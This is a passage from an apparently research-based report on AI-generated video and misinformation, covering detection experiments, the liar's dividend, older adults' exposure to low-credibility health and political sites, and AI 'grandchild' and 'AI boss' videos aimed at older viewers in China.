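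The exposure was a single session, so the experiment can't show whether the doubt lasts until the next morning, or what years of watching real and generated videos together would do. People might become steadily more suspicious, or they might get used to it. The participants may also have been making a reasonable guess, since someone who has just watched a run of AI clips has good reason to suspect that the next clip from the same researchers is AI too. The second part contained no generated videos, so the experiment couldn't test whether the suspicious group would also have caught more fakes.

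An earlier experiment, *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025), did include both real and fake items. Some of its 897 Canadian participants watched a two-minute video about how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a fake news story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. Others watched a similar video about making art, and the rest watched no video. Everyone then saw four real news items and four AI-generated fakes, each a headline with a picture, and judged whether the events had ever occurred.

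People who had seen the warning about fake news had 16% higher odds of calling an item false. If they would otherwise have called half of the items false, this would raise the share to about 54%. The increase applied to both real and fake news. They could hardly tell the two apart, with a sensitivity (d′) of 0.14, compared with 0.12 in the group that saw no video. Many who watched the warning wrote that they felt scared and didn't know what to believe any more.

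The effect was small, and when the researchers calculated each person's response tendency, the differences between the groups were too uncertain to count as evidence. The items were also still pictures from 2023. Even so, the results of the two experiments are in the same direction, and the Canadian one suggests that hearing about convincing fakes may be enough to make people trust real news less, even if they haven't seen any.

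Eye movements suggest a possible mechanism. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, people's gaze depended more on whether they thought a clip was generated than on whether it was. A suspicious viewer looks for anomalies, and real phone footage has many, such as blur, odd shadows and compression errors that make a hand look melted.

### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone filmed doing something wrong can more plausibly dismiss the real footage as fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend.

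The denial can work without convincing everyone. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) describes how this could happen at the International Criminal Court. A commander whose unlawful order is on video may say that somebody cloned the voice. Even if the judges reject this claim, it may delay the trial, force an expensive dispute between experts and give the commander's supporters something to repeat in public.

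*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as a calculation. Some cameras can attach a verifiable signature to a recording, and the calculation asks how likely an unsigned recording is to be fake. In a simple version, where no fake has a valid signature,

deniability = p ÷ [p + (1 − p)(1 − s)]

where p is the share of recordings that people believe are fabricated and s is the share of genuine recordings with a signature. The table gives the deniability of a genuine recording that has none.

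| Share believed fabricated | No genuine recordings signed | Half signed | 90% signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 91% |

The table's columns show that a liar gains as people come to think fakes are more common, whether or not they are right. Its rows show that signatures protect the recordings that have them but make all the others easier to deny. That would be a problem for a bystander with a cheap phone, or for someone whose signed video lost its metadata when a platform processed it. However, the formula treats a recording as a random draw, while viewers may also know who filmed it, whether other cameras caught the same event and whether the accused has lied before.

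Schiff, Schiff and Bueno provide the best experimental evidence that denials work. In their five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between 2020 and 2022, politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation won back some support when people had only read about it, but the tactic largely failed when there was video. The experiments took place before generators could produce a plausible speech from a description, so video may since have become somewhat easier to dismiss.

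*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) examines real-world denials and fakes from Sudan's civil war, which began in April 2023 between the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. The study compares comments on two X posts, both about sound recordings rather than video.

In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol falsely claimed that a leaked conversation between him and other political figures was AI-generated. Mohamed classified 105 of the most-liked comments and found that 91.4% rejected Ardol's post and only 1.9% accepted it, so the liar's dividend was close to zero. Many commenters argued that AI couldn't yet produce a recording with three speakers, overlapping voices and a satellite-navigation voice in the background. They were right at the time, but this argument gets weaker as generators improve.

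In March 2024 the Israeli news presenter Jonny Gould posted the other recording, in which the Sudanese army's leader, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, supposedly ordered attacks on civilians. The Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports found that it was AI-generated. Of 106 comments, 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% trusted the post.

This is weaker evidence of good detection than it seems, because AI made up only 10.3% of the reasons that Mohamed identified. Distrust of Gould as a source made up 37%. Another 16.4% came from people who accepted the recording as real but disputed what Gould said about it, for example by arguing that the army was right to occupy the buildings. Mohamed concludes that commenters judged mainly by their political loyalties. If so, the same people could fall for a fake that supports their own side.

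Rumours about the paramilitary leader known as Hemedti show that people can create doubt about what is real without fabricating a video. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread the story that he was dead and that any footage of him was AI-generated. In a later survey by Beam Reports, 378 people said they had seen a video of him after hearing the rumour. Of these, 52.6% thought the video was real, while the rest disbelieved it or weren't sure.

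Mohamed acknowledges that comments are a poor substitute for asking people what they believe. People who comment on wartime politics are probably more partisan than those who just read, and choosing the most-liked comments favours what the majority already thinks. The label "distrusting" covered doubts about the story as well as the recording. The study is therefore better evidence of how people argue over suspected fakes than of how many Sudanese were deceived.

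Real footage can still influence events. WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, describes recent recordings of abuses and executions that contradicted official statements and forced political and institutional responses.

### Are the fears exaggerated?

Some researchers think the debate overstates the danger. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that using generative AI to make misinformation more plentiful, polished or personal would change little. People already had access to more falsehoods than they cared to read, and most saw very few. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, they also argued that polish can conflict with looking authentic, and that personalised messages have limited effects because most recipients don't pay attention to them.

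Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* and found that the large effects many people had predicted from generative AI did not appear, and that traditional sources of influence mattered much more. Counts of misleading posts also support the sceptics. A study by Drolsbach and Pröllochs, summarised in Indicator's *Prevalence, effects, formats, and labeling of AI-generated deceptive content*, found AI-generated material in only 5% of about 90,000 misleading posts on X over two years. Exposure to misinformation is also concentrated in a minority of users, many of them older, as the next section describes.

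However, most of this evidence predates realistic video feeds. The 2024 elections and the posts on X both came before Veo 3. The argument about polish is now particularly weak, because current generators can imitate shaky phone footage, so a fake can look both good and authentic. The argument about demand is also weaker in a short-video feed, where people see falsehoods they never looked for.

Those are reasons to collect new evidence, but they don't show that the sceptics were wrong. People still have limited time to watch, and even a more realistic fake has to overcome loyalties that a single message rarely shifts. The sceptics' case is strongest on elections and weakest on trust in real footage, because a campaign of fake videos can leave votes unchanged and still make people doubt genuine recordings.

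Alarm can add to that doubt. In October 2026 Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated media, estimated that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. Whether that figure is right depends heavily on what counts as fake. A viewer who takes it to mean that half of all recordings of crimes are fabricated would give any liar the outcome in the bottom row of the table above.

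So far, most people don't seem to have lost trust entirely. *Between Concern and Epistemic Vigilance* draws on 90 interviews from 2024 with 45 news users in Mexico, the United States and Britain. They described their trust as brittle, but it had not collapsed.

### When doubt helps

Some loss of trust is justified. Someone who assumed every video was a faithful record was usually right in 2020 but would make more mistakes now. Doubt can also lead people to better sources.

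In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues tested this by giving some readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung material on how hard it is to tell AI-generated images from real ones. These readers' concern about misinformation rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and their trust in news, including the Süddeutsche itself, fell by 0.1. Yet they visited its website and app 2.5% more often in the following days. After five months, 1.1% more of them were still subscribers, and about a third fewer had left. The researchers argue that a fairly reliable source becomes more valuable when everything else gets less reliable.

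These readers already had a newspaper they trusted more than most sources. Someone who gets all their news from strangers' clips may have no comparable source, and the same doubt could lead them to stop following the news altogether.

The measures from the detection experiments help distinguish useful caution from general distrust. The table applies them to a feed of 1,000 clips, 200 of them generated. The typical viewer has the average scores that Xue and colleagues found. The distrustful viewer has the same sensitivity but leans heavily towards answering "AI" (c = −0.5). The cautious viewer doesn't lean that way and has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.27, about what the members of r/RealOrAI achieved together.

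| Viewer | Generated clips rejected | Recorded clips rejected | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 124 of 200 | 288 of 800 | 64% |
| Distrustful | 159 of 200 | 454 of 800 | 51% |
| Cautious | 147 of 200 | 210 of 800 | 74% |

The distrustful viewer catches the most fakes but is the least accurate overall. This viewer would still get the highest score in a media literacy course that counted only the fakes caught.

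Nobody can calculate these scores outside a laboratory, but behaviour gives some clues. Cautious people can say what would change their minds, such as a second video from another angle, and do change them when it turns up. They are also as suspicious of a clip that embarrasses their opponents as of one that embarrasses their friends. By that standard, much of the doubt in the Sudanese comments was partisanship, even when it led to the right answer.

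In Michigan Public's *AI video slop is everywhere*, the investigator Kolina Koltai warns that assuming everything is fake is just as dangerous as assuming everything is real. Mike Caulfield, who co-wrote a book on checking online claims, recommends waiting, because other videos or news reports often confirm a real event within hours. Viewers can leave the question open until then, but most of these experiments required a yes-or-no judgement.

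## How much misleading material older people encounter

The belief that older people see more misinformation than anyone else comes largely from research on the 2016 US election. In *Less than you think*, Guess, Nagler and Tucker (2019) matched survey answers to the Facebook profiles of 1,191 Americans. People over 65 had shared an average of 0.75 articles from fake-news sites, compared with 0.26 in the next-oldest group. With ideology, education and the total number of links shared held constant, the oldest group had shared nearly seven times as many as the youngest, or three to four times as many when a different list of fake-news sites was used. But sharing was rare at every age, and only 8.5% of all these users had shared even one such article.

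Guess and colleagues couldn't see anyone's News Feed, so they couldn't tell whether older people were more willing to share fake news or saw more of it. Researchers can come closer to an answer with trace data, which are records of what people visited or watched.

### Three elections

Moore, Dahlke and Hancock (2023), in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election*, recorded 7.5 million website visits by 1,151 American adults from four weeks before the vote until a week after it. They followed the method of a 2016 study to compare the two elections. *Exposure to (AI-Generated) Untrustworthy Websites in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* extends the series with 6 million visits by 1,069 adults. The table's overall figure for 2024 comes from *Trends in the Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites* (Bruns, 2026), a report of a conference talk on the project.

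| Election | All adults who visited an untrustworthy site | People aged 65 and over who did | Over-65s compared with under-30s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 44.3% | 56.2% | 1.6 times as likely |
| 2020 | 26.2% | 37.4% | 2.1 times as likely |
| 2024 | About 16% | – | Still more likely, by a smaller margin |

The gap between the age groups was around 20 percentage points in both 2016 and 2020, even though the ratio rose from 1.6 to 2.1. The ratios imply that about 35% of under-30s visited such a site in 2016 and about 18% in 2020. Both groups' figures fell by a similar number of points, which raised the ratio because the younger group started from a lower figure.

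About half of the gap in 2020 seems to come from differences between the groups other than age. After Moore and colleagues adjusted for candidate preference, political interest and knowledge, education, gender and race, over-65s were still 11 percentage points more likely than under-30s to visit an untrustworthy site.

AI-generated untrustworthy websites reached more people in 2024 than before, but they made up a small fraction of the exposure, and the preprint found no pronounced difference between demographic groups. Although this result is about websites rather than videos, it is a reason not to assume that the age pattern for older kinds of misinformation also holds for AI-generated material.

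These studies label whole sites "untrustworthy", so they count visits to accurate articles on those sites and miss visits to false articles on other sites. Lyons, Montgomery and Reifler (2024) point out in *Partisanship and older Americans' engagement with dubious political news* that many of the listed sites mix false stories with "hyperpartisan" ones, which are heavily slanted but based on real events. Some of older people's extra exposure is therefore to slanted news rather than invented stories.

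Their own data, from 2018, covered the browsing of 4,484 Americans. Between 90% and 94% visited no dubious news site in the weeks or days after each of three surveys. People over 60 made about half a visit more to dubious sites than people under 30, and about 14 more visits to mainstream news sites. Dubious sites also made up a larger share of older people's news visits, so reading more news of every kind does not fully explain the difference.

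The pattern may apply to only some older people. In a June 2026 talk, Lyons argued that older Republicans account for the link between age and exposure, partly because most dubious political content in the United States leans to the right (summarised in Bruns, 2026, *Older Republicans Appear More Discerning on False Information*). All the browsing data here are American, and the age pattern might be weaker or different in a country with a different supply of misinformation.

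### Health websites and YouTube

Visits to misleading political sites are a poor guide to how much misleading health content people see, and health matters more to many older people. Until recently, research on health misinformation relied mostly on asking people what they had seen. *Exposure to low-credibility online health content is limited* (Lyons, King and colleagues, *Nature Aging*, February 2026) instead combined a survey of 1,059 American adults with four weeks of data on their browsing and YouTube viewing.

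The participants opened about 9 million web addresses, including 500,000 YouTube videos, according to the University of Utah's *Online exposure to medical misinformation concentrated among older adults*. The researchers picked out the health sites and identified those with low credibility. These low-credibility sites received only 3% of health-related visits, and 13% of participants visited at least one.

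Visits to low-credibility health sites rose with age, both in number and as a share of all health browsing. Lyons describes the people with high exposure as outliers, most of them older, and stresses that "not all older adults are like this". The age difference was much smaller than for politics. Lyons's explanation is that people find politics more entertaining, and that sharing a false health claim doesn't give them the pleasure of putting down the other side.

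The university also reports that the top tenth of participants accounted for more than three-quarters of the visits to low-credibility health sites. That share follows almost automatically from the fact that only 13% of participants visited such a site. If each of them had gone exactly once, a tenth of all participants could still account for 10 ÷ 13 = 77% of the visits. The share is therefore less informative than the fact that 87% of participants made no such visit in four weeks.

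Thirteen per cent of 1,059 is only about 138 people of all ages. That is enough to show that exposure increases with age, but an exact figure for how many times higher it is among people over 70, for example, would depend on a few dozen individuals.

### A higher share of fewer videos

On YouTube, older participants watched less overall, but a higher proportion of what they watched came from low-credibility sources. Because they watched less, the higher proportion does not necessarily mean that they saw more misleading videos.

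| | Ruth, 71 | Dan, 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos watched in a month | 100 | 800 |
| Misleading videos among them | 8 | 24 |
| Misleading share | 8% | 3% |

Misleading videos make up more than twice as large a share of what Ruth sees as of what Dan sees, but Dan sees three times as many of them. A newspaper could truthfully report either person as the more exposed, depending on whether it used the share or the number.

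Whether the count or the share of misleading videos matters more depends on the harm. If people come to believe a claim because they have heard it often, the count is the better measure, and Dan is at greater risk. If the danger is that someone learns about a subject only from bad sources, the share is more useful. Dan's 24 misleading videos are mixed in with 776 others, some of which may contradict them. Ruth sees only 92 others, and if most of those are about gardening, her eight misleading videos could be nearly everything she sees about medicine.

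In Great Britain, 45% of people aged 55 and over watch short-form video at least weekly, compared with 85% of those aged 16 to 24, according to October 2025 YouGov data in EMARKETER's *Short-form video commands young British viewers*. Older viewers would have to see nearly twice as many fabricated videos each as younger viewers (85 ÷ 45 ≈ 1.9) for the two age groups to have the same average per person, counting people who don't watch.

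### Why older people's share is higher

Older people have more illnesses and more medical decisions to make, so they look up health information more often. This would raise the number of bad pages they see even if they chose their sources as younger people do. At the average rate of 3%, someone who visits 200 health pages instead of 100 would see six bad pages instead of three. But extra searching can't explain a higher share of bad pages, and Lyons and colleagues conclude that the volume of health browsing is not the only reason for the age difference.

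Participants who accepted false health claims, or who had a more conspiratorial outlook, were more likely to visit low-credibility health sites. They may have gone looking for material that agreed with them. Or earlier visits to these sites could have produced the beliefs, because the researchers didn't ask about them until midway through the four weeks.

People who read low-credibility political news were also more likely to visit low-credibility health sites. Politics might therefore explain some of the age difference in visits to those health sites, since partisan feeling is stronger among older Americans. In the 2018 surveys, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party was about 11 points wider among those over 60 than among those under 30, on a 100-point scale. Lyons told the Harvard Gazette (*Why are older adults more likely to share misinformation online?*,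 2026) that older people tend to rely more on what they already know, and that in politics this knowledge is more likely to be partisan.

Limited skill with the internet is the more familiar explanation. Lyons accepts that digital literacy falls with age, but in the same samples news literacy (an understanding of how news is produced) rises with age. The 2018 surveys didn't measure digital literacy directly, so they can't rule out limited skill as a cause of older people's browsing habits. Whether older people are worse at recognising fakes is a separate question, which the next section considers.

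Some of the most direct evidence concerns habit. The Utah team looked at which page people had been on just before they reached a low-credibility health site. Most had typed in the address, used a bookmark or something similar, or clicked through from another low-credibility site. Few had come from a search engine or Facebook, and few from partisan news sites, even though readers of partisan news were more likely to visit low-credibility health sites. Public Health Post's *Down the Misinformation Rabbit Hole* describes moving between low-credibility sites as "following one untrustworthy link after another". Here "rabbit hole" refers to links on the sites themselves, not to the effect of a recommendation system, as it often does.

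Research on search engines also suggests that people rarely reach unreliable sites by accident. In *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, people who searched specifically for an unreliable site went on to engage with one about 93% of the time, compared with 0.3% after other searches.

None of these studies can separate the effects of age from those of generation. People who were 70 in 2023 first used the web in middle age, after decades of newspapers and television. Today's 30-year-olds may keep their current habits at 70, or become more partisan and more interested in their health, as their parents did. Researchers would need to follow the same people for decades to find out.

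### Whether the feed is to blame

The evidence on website visits gives little support to the idea that social media feeds lead older people to misinformation. The share of visits to untrustworthy sites that came from Facebook fell from 15.1% around the 2016 election to 5.6% around the 2020 election, and Bruns puts the latest figure at about 3%. The share from X, however, was larger in 2024 than before. An older person with a favourite alternative-health site would probably keep visiting it without social media feeds.

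But these referral figures capture only immediate clicks. Moore and colleagues credited Facebook with a visit if it was among the person's three previous sites and they had been there within the last 30 seconds. If a man saw a clip at breakfast about a miracle tea and typed the seller's address into his browser that evening, the data would show a direct visit, even though the clip had prompted it.

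A bigger problem is that people can see misinformation in a feed without clicking on anything. Scrolling through Facebook in a browser doesn't change the web address, so the record shows one visit to facebook.com, whatever the feed contained. App use isn't recorded at all, because the tracking software runs inside the browser. Moore and colleagues found that 34.2% of participants visited an untrustworthy site on a computer but only 13% on a phone or tablet, where people do more of their reading in apps. They suggest that some of the decline in these visits since 2016 may be due to misinformation moving to places such as WhatsApp and TikTok, where they couldn't track it.

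The size of the Utah sample's YouTube record gives an idea of how much may be missing. It contains half a million videos over four weeks, or about 17 per person per day. A viewer watching twenty-second clips in a short-video feed gets through 17 in less than six minutes.

Habit and prior belief could also affect exposure differently in a feed than on the web. People who want dubious health advice have to search for it on the web, but in an app they only have to keep watching when it appears, and a ranking system may then show them more. Because the interest is the viewer's but software does most of the choosing, it may not be possible to attribute the exposure to only one of them. The result would not necessarily be worse than on the web. In the TikTok audit by Pecher and colleagues, accounts that searched for vaccine videos were soon shown far more videos about cooking than about vaccines,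 whereas people who run low-credibility websites have no reason to steer readers to unrelated topics.

### Older people on short-video apps

Older people use these apps less than younger people, but many still do. The Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,022 American adults between February and June 2025. Around 64% of those aged 65 and over used YouTube (as summarized by Creator Handbook), and 19% used Instagram (as reported in Briefly's *One platform still dominates as Americans' social media habits shift*). In an earlier Pew survey, reported by Social Media Today, 15% of this age group used Instagram and 10% used TikTok, compared with 62% of people under 30 who used TikTok. TikTok has grown since then, so the percentage of over-65s who use it may now be higher.

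These figures count anyone who uses the platform, including people who watch long videos on YouTube but have never opened Shorts. Facebook, which includes Reels, also remains popular with older Americans. An older American who sees a fabricated video in a feed is therefore more likely to see it on YouTube or Facebook than on TikTok. However, most of the audits with artificial accounts tested TikTok, and none of those described earlier tested Facebook Reels.

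In China, researchers have asked older people about short video directly, but not in much detail. Luo, Yu and Kuang (2024), in *Effects and Mechanisms of TikTok Use on Self-Rated Health of Older Adults*, used a 2020 national survey that asked 6,784 people aged 60 and over whether they had watched a short-video app in the past week. Those who had watched one rated their health slightly better, by 0.125 points on a five-point scale. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of watching. They tried to correct for differences between users and non-users, but healthier people may still be more likely to take up a new app. Their measure also doesn't distinguish someone who watched a single clip from someone who watched for five hours a day.

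Chinese newspapers report more concern. Cheng (2026), in *More seniors grow addicted to the internet*, quotes someone whose father is "crazy about" livestreams on Douyin and sends money to the women who host them. Experts in the article blame loneliness and call for better protection against fraud. This example describes one family and concerns livestreams more than the feed of recorded clips, and livestream hosts are usually real people.

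No figure was found for the time older people spend on Douyin, Kuaishou, TikTok, Reels or Shorts. The nearest is an average for Chinese users of all ages, who spent 201 minutes a day on online video and audio services in December 2025, according to Guangming Daily's *《中国网络视听发展研究报告(2026)》出炉* (2026). According to the same industry report, there were more than 2 billion AI-generated video and audio items in 2025, over 14 times as many as in 2024. An older person whose viewing habits stayed the same could therefore have encountered much more generated material in 2025 than in 2024, depending on what the feed selected.

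### What nobody has measured

No known study has used trace data or data donation to examine what older people see in short-video feeds, though one may exist. Without such a study, nobody can say with confidence whether older people see more fabricated videos than younger people do, or whether these videos make up a larger share of what they watch.

Existing reviews don't fill this gap. *Older adults and online health misinformation* (Hu, Jin and Zhang, 2026) reviews 26 studies published between 2000 and 2024, and links older people's vulnerability to cognitive decline, limited digital and health literacy, emotions and social relationships. But it found that most of the studies didn't analyse particular platforms, definitions were inconsistent, and COVID-19 dominated the subject. Following a neighbour's vaccine advice on Facebook and watching an AI-generated doctor on Douyin could therefore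 be put in the same category.

A more basic problem with using surveys to measure exposure is that people do not always recognise misinformation. *Exposure to health misinformation on social media across key health domains* (Çeleğen and Sarıöz, 2026) reviewed studies that either asked people whether they had encountered misinformation or showed them particular false claims and asked whether they had seen those before. Answers to the first kind of question depend on what people believed was false. Someone who saw ten fabricated videos and believed them all would report none, while someone who wrongly doubted ten real videos might report ten. If age affects how well people recognise fakes, or how readily they suspect them, the answers would differ by age even if exposure did not.

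Data donation avoids the problem. Users request their viewing history from the platform, including what they watched in the app, and pass it to researchers. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) draws on 9.2 million video views donated by just 347 people. The files record when each video started, and *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) shows that researchers can use them to work out how long a person watched most videos.

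So far the donors have been mostly young. The sample in *Counting How the Seconds Count* skewed young, as TikTok's audience does, and few of the donors in *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) were even between 35 and 44. Older people may need help requesting and uploading the files, and those who manage it without help are probably more skilled with technology than those who don't.

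A study of older donors would also need to be fairly large. If a small minority sees most of the misleading material, as happens on the web, a sample of 50 people would include only about five from the most exposed tenth, and one unusual person could change the result.

Researchers would also have to work quickly, because a donated history contains only links to the videos. In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, the team could retrieve information for only about 70% of the videos in each person's history. The missing ones would include any that a platform had removed for deceiving viewers, so a study that waited too long would undercount misleading videos.

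## How older viewers judge fabricated videos, and what is aimed at them

People often assume that older viewers are easier to fool with fabricated video. The clearest support for this comes from experiments with still pictures. Studies of video have had mixed results, and few were designed to compare age groups.

### Generated faces and edited photographs

In *When fakes feel real*, Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of 61 people aged 18 to 37 and 86 aged 60 to 89 while they rated how likely faces were to be real. Each person saw 40 photographs of real people and 40 faces from StyleGAN2, an image generator several years older than today's video generators. Each face appeared alone for three seconds, then with a rating scale for another three. The table converts the published averages back to percentages.

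| | Aged 18–37 | Aged 60–89 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs rated as real | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Generated faces rated as real | 54.3% | 62.8% |

Both the younger and older groups thought the generated faces were more likely to be real than the photographs, by about 2.5 percentage points in the younger group and 11 in the older one. The two groups rated the photographs almost identically, so the older group was more trusting only of the generated faces.

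One possible reason for the age gap is that generators tend to reproduce the most common features in their training data, so they produce rather average faces, which tend to feel familiar. Older people rely more on familiarity when they judge what they have seen. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly, and the brain scans don't explain the gap either. A region that responds to untrustworthy faces was less active when people looked at generated faces, but the difference was about the same in both age groups.

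The researchers removed generated faces with obvious flaws but chose the photographs at random, so the result applies to good fakes. When someone failed to answer in time, the software recorded 50%. Slow answers would have pulled the older group's ratings towards the middle, so they can't explain why those ratings were higher. The older participants were healthy and averaged 17 years of education, two more than the younger ones. The gap could be larger in the general population.

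*Investigating age-related differences in ability to distinguish between original and manipulated images* (2022) found a smaller disadvantage with edited photographs. Older adults were slightly less accurate than younger and middle-aged adults, which may be partly due to what they looked for. They were more likely to say they checked shadows and lighting, which wasn't associated with better performance, and less likely to use some of the checks that were.

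Another study of still images, *Differential Vulnerability to AI-Generated Images* (2026), reports that older adults and children differ in how accurately they recognise generated pictures. This difference is weak evidence about ageing, because children are still developing and have had much less time to learn what the world looks like. Comparing older adults with people in their thirties would be more useful.

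The most quotable figures come from the weakest source, The CareSide's *AI Content Detection Study*, an online quiz by a home-care company. People aged 65 and over scored 65.5% on average, compared with 79.8% for those aged 18 to 29. An online quiz gives little control over who takes part, and the older people who find one on a care company's website may differ from the younger people who do in more than age. The older group's score is also slightly higher than the 62.5% that adults of all ages scored in the experiment by Xue and colleagues, so the choice of items could matter more than age.

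### Moving pictures

For video, Washburn and colleagues cite a recent overview that found no consistent relationship between age and the ability to detect deepfakes. They also cite one study in which older adults had more trouble than younger ones with fake video, and another with the same result for fake audio.

The overview's finding of "no consistent relationship" with age does not rule out a difference. The studies it covers were not designed to examine age, and some included few older people. A study of 50 people over 65 and 50 under 30, with scores that varied as much as those in the experiment by Xue and colleagues, would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 8 percentage points and would usually miss a gap of 4. Several such studies could easily produce conflicting results even if older viewers were slightly worse.

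Video might be different from still faces. A video also has a voice, gestures and a story, and someone with fifty years' experience of doctors may notice that a fabricated one talks strangely. But the viewer has to notice errors that last a fraction of a second. Nobody has yet established which of these matters more, so the result for still faces is a reason to test older people with video, but it doesn't predict how they would do.

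Still images of faces also matter, however, because people use them as profile pictures, and a fraud that starts with a video often continues with a photograph in a private message.

### Sure, but without stable criteria

Older participants in the experiment by Xue and colleagues were more overconfident than younger ones. In *AI virtual digital human influencers vs. human influencers*, Zhang (2026) studied confidence among older Chinese viewers of health clips that featured either real doctors or AI-generated presenters.

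The first part was a questionnaire for 101 people aged 60 and over. On a five-point scale, their average agreement was 3.95 that they were confident of telling the two kinds of presenter apart, and 3.84 that they could usually do so easily. Zhang reports an overall "recognition ability" of 3.97, but this includes a third statement, about usually noticing the platform's warning that a clip may be AI-generated (4.11), which is a different skill from recognising a generated face. Without that statement the average is 3.9, so respondents were still confident in their ability.

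The second part involved 18 people at an activity centre, in three groups of six. Two groups watched Douyin clips of doctors and clips of AI-generated presenters reading the same material, each group in the opposite order. The third group watched neither. Beforehand, one participant said a single look was usually enough to tell. Another remembered an AI version of a well-known businessman whose face had looked stiff. After watching the clips, most admitted they had struggled to tell which presenters were real. One said they would have to look closely if someone told them a presenter was fake.

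Zhang concludes that participants were highly confident but had low ability. The evidence for low ability comes from what they said in interviews rather than from a scored test, so some may have done better than they thought. The study also had no younger group for comparison. Most Americans in the Verasight poll thought they could recognise AI-generated video too, so confidence without reliable criteria may be common at every age.

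Zhang's sample is also likely to be missing the people who are easiest to fool. Participants had to say that they had watched at least one AI-generated health video, which would exclude people who had never recognised one. The questionnaire spread through Zhang's own contacts, and half of the respondents had a university education.

The answers still give some idea of how these viewers judge a presenter. When they ranked seven features of AI-generated presenters, half put a natural, clear voice first. Facial expression came second, and whether the presenter looked like a real person came sixth. Now that generators produce fluent speech, a natural voice is a poor sign that a presenter is real, though it was a reasonable one when synthetic speech sounded flat. Several participants paid attention to platform notices such as "suspected AI-generated", which helps only when the platform has detected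 the clip.

Respondents also gave answers that don't fit together well. On average, they agreed that they thought deeply about the logic of health videos and checked the sources (4.23), but also that they often judged quickly from the presenter's image or the number of likes (3.59). They may do both at different times, or some may tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of content. That tendency would also inflate their stated confidence.

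Some participants didn't think it mattered whether a presenter was real, as long as the advice made sense. That is a defensible way to judge a claim about protein or blood clots if the viewer knows enough to recognise bad advice, but the study can't show whether these participants knew enough. Respondents said they had learned slightly more from doctors (4.33) than from AI-generated presenters (4.07), though people can feel better informed after hearing something false.

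### AI grandchildren

Some producers make generated videos specifically for older viewers, who are a large market. In March 2025, people over 50 made up just over a fifth of users on both Douyin (about 213 million people) and Kuaishou (about 123 million), according to figures in *Understanding Older Adults’ Experiences of Support, Concerns, and Risks* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

Song and colleagues analysed 224 popular videos from the two apps, published between March 2022 and July 2025, in which AI-generated characters address the viewer as a relative. Of the characters, 56 were children, 165 were young adults and only three were middle-aged or older. They looked human, spoke slowly and clearly, and called the viewer "grandma", "mom" or "sister". Many had jobs that a Chinese family might be proud of, such as doctor, pilot or soldier, and some spoke over sentimental ballads about parents.

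The characters in these scripts offer affection and then ask for something small in return. An AI grandson says it is his birthday and asks grandma for "a little red flower", meaning a like. Another character asks the viewer to "light up all the lamps", which includes tapping the star-shaped button that saves the video. The viewer means these as kind gestures, but the ranking system treats them as signs of interest, which helps the account's next video reach her. The Douyin videos averaged 75,491 likes, but the researchers had collected the top results for each search term, so a typical video of this kind probably gets far fewer.

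They also interviewed 16 people aged 52 to 75 who watched such characters. These viewers knew that the characters were artificial and enjoyed them anyway. One woman called two AI grandchildren "my little baby" and felt happier when they told her she was blessed. Others liked hearing about recipes or periods of history that their children knew nothing about. Several liked having no obligations to an AI grandchild, which is always patient and never needs looking after.

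Getting better at spotting generated faces would change very little for these people, because they already knew the figures were generated. If they made a mistake, it was about money. Several interviewees had bought products that the characters recommended, and one woman thought digital figures were "more pure" than human influencers because no profit was involved. But somebody owns the script, the account and the shop behind these figures. An "AI-generated" label could even strengthen this misplaced trust, because viewers would learn from it that no human salesperson is speaking.

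Some interviewees feared a criminal might clone a relative's face and use it to ask them for money. Others thought affection for an AI character might take something away from their families. One man noticed that he was comparing his grandchildren with the sweet, obedient ones on the screen, and thought this was unfair to the real children.

The interviewees may understand these videos better than most viewers do, because of how they were recruited. The researchers first messaged about 50 people through the videos, and nobody replied. They then found most participants through the participants' adult children or friends. People with helpful children are more likely to have heard that a character is artificial, while a lonely viewer who believes her AI grandson is real is hard to recruit. Understanding varied even among the interviewees. One 75-year-old woman was unfamiliar with the concept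 of AI, although human-like AI characters made her proud of China's progress.

### AI bosses

Romantic characters also appeal to affection, but in their case the deception can matter a great deal. "AI bosses" are generated businessmen who court middle-aged and older women. A China Newsweek report, reprinted by a Zhejiang newspaper on 10 March 2026, describes what happened when the magazine's reporters responded to some of them (中国新闻周刊's *“霸总”围猎中老年女性，人大代表急了* (2026)).

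The reporters followed several AI bosses and immediately received a private message with a link that promised "big brother's" contact details. The link led to a matchmaking company in Guizhou. When they asked for the man's telephone number, an employee said they would first have to pay 980 yuan for membership.

They then made three ten-second AI-boss videos. One tool took six hours to produce a clip, and another took two to three. They posted the videos from a new account, which gained more than 500 followers in less than 18 hours. The most popular video had 12,000 views, and the other two had more than 5,000 each. Many middle-aged and older women left comments or sent messages, and some volunteered their age or date of birth.

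In one clip, the man was supposed to slowly take out a diamond ring, but he picked up only the diamond and left the band in the box. Nobody pointed this out. Viewers may have noticed and said nothing, and some followers may have been bots or people in the same business. Still, strangers sent the account personal information within a day, even though it had no history or reputation and the proposal clip was visibly flawed.

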